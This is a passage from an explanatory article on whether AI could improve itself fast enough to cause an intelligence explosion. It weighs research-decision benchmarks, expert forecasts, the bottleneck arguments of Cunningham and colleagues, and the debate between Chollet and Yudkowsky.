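Anthropic also compared the decisions that people and models made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. A model can choose well at single steps and still fail to notice over several days that the whole plan is bad, so this result need not conflict with the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues saw. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that growing AI participation in research doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained process of self-improvement.

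Forecasters disagree too. In a survey METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029, while people with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the survey's, because a system could build its successor unaided and still produce one that is only slightly better.

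### A narrow loop with narrow results

Cunningham and colleagues also ask what happens if AI becomes very good at improving algorithms and not at much else. In their model, the feedback loop depends only on this narrow capability, not on the broad capability that determines how useful AI is to the rest of the economy. AI could therefore speed up its own development without speeding up medicine or management to a similar degree. They expect the fastest gains where a computer can easily check the answer, as in software, games and mathematics.

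If AI can improve only part of the process of developing AI, the result may be only a short burst of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper roughly halves the total cost, and then progress stalls until someone improves the other. Some processes can also be improved only a little. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

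Limited computing power could slow the loop in another way. Many algorithmic advances help only very large training runs, so a laboratory with better algorithms and the same computers might not be able to use them. Good data could also run short. But a lucky discovery might speed the loop up. If a narrow system searching for better scores found a way for models to learn from very few examples, the benefits could quickly spread to tasks that nobody can score automatically.

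### Chollet's objection

In his well-known 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems, as Kelly and LeCun's group have also argued. He also argued that people's bodies, surroundings, tools, books and contact with other people matter as much as their brains in making them capable. As evidence, he said that people with extraordinarily high IQs mostly lead ordinary lives, and that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed a mind greater than their own.

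Chollet's last argument is about systems that already improve themselves. Science, for example, produces instruments and computers that help people do more science. The number of scientists has also grown exponentially. Yet Chollet thinks progress has been roughly linear, and that physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. He thinks progress hasn't sped up because discoveries get harder, researchers need longer training, and large groups struggle to share what they know.

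Yudkowsky replied within weeks that specialisation is a weak objection because the world is full of regularities that one kind of mind can exploit in many places, which is why brains that evolved among stone tools could get people to the Moon. He also thought the gap between chimpanzees and people was a better guide to the value of improving a brain than the small differences among people. Chollet can answer that culture explains much of that gap. Chollet's point about billions of brains is weaker, because the same reasoning in 1900 would have implied that nobody could build an aeroplane. Thousands of people with shared tools also work together to design AI, so a machine that joined them wouldn't have to match civilisation alone.

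The argument from science is stronger. It is hard to say whether progress in physics is linear, since discoveries have no natural unit. But Cunningham and colleagues cite economists who measured progress in industries from farming to computer chips and found that steady growth has required more and more research effort. A discovery in physics may give researchers better instruments, but it doesn't produce more physicists or make their brains work faster. If AI systems do the research, though, better systems can directly provide more and better researchers. Whether that is enough to outpace the rising difficulty depends on the quantities that Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure, and can't be determined from Chollet's history.

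Research could still speed up greatly despite his bottlenecks. If AI systems did 80 per cent of a laboratory's work 100 times faster, the remaining 20 per cent would limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. There would be no intelligence explosion, but the laboratory would complete almost five years of its former research in one year.
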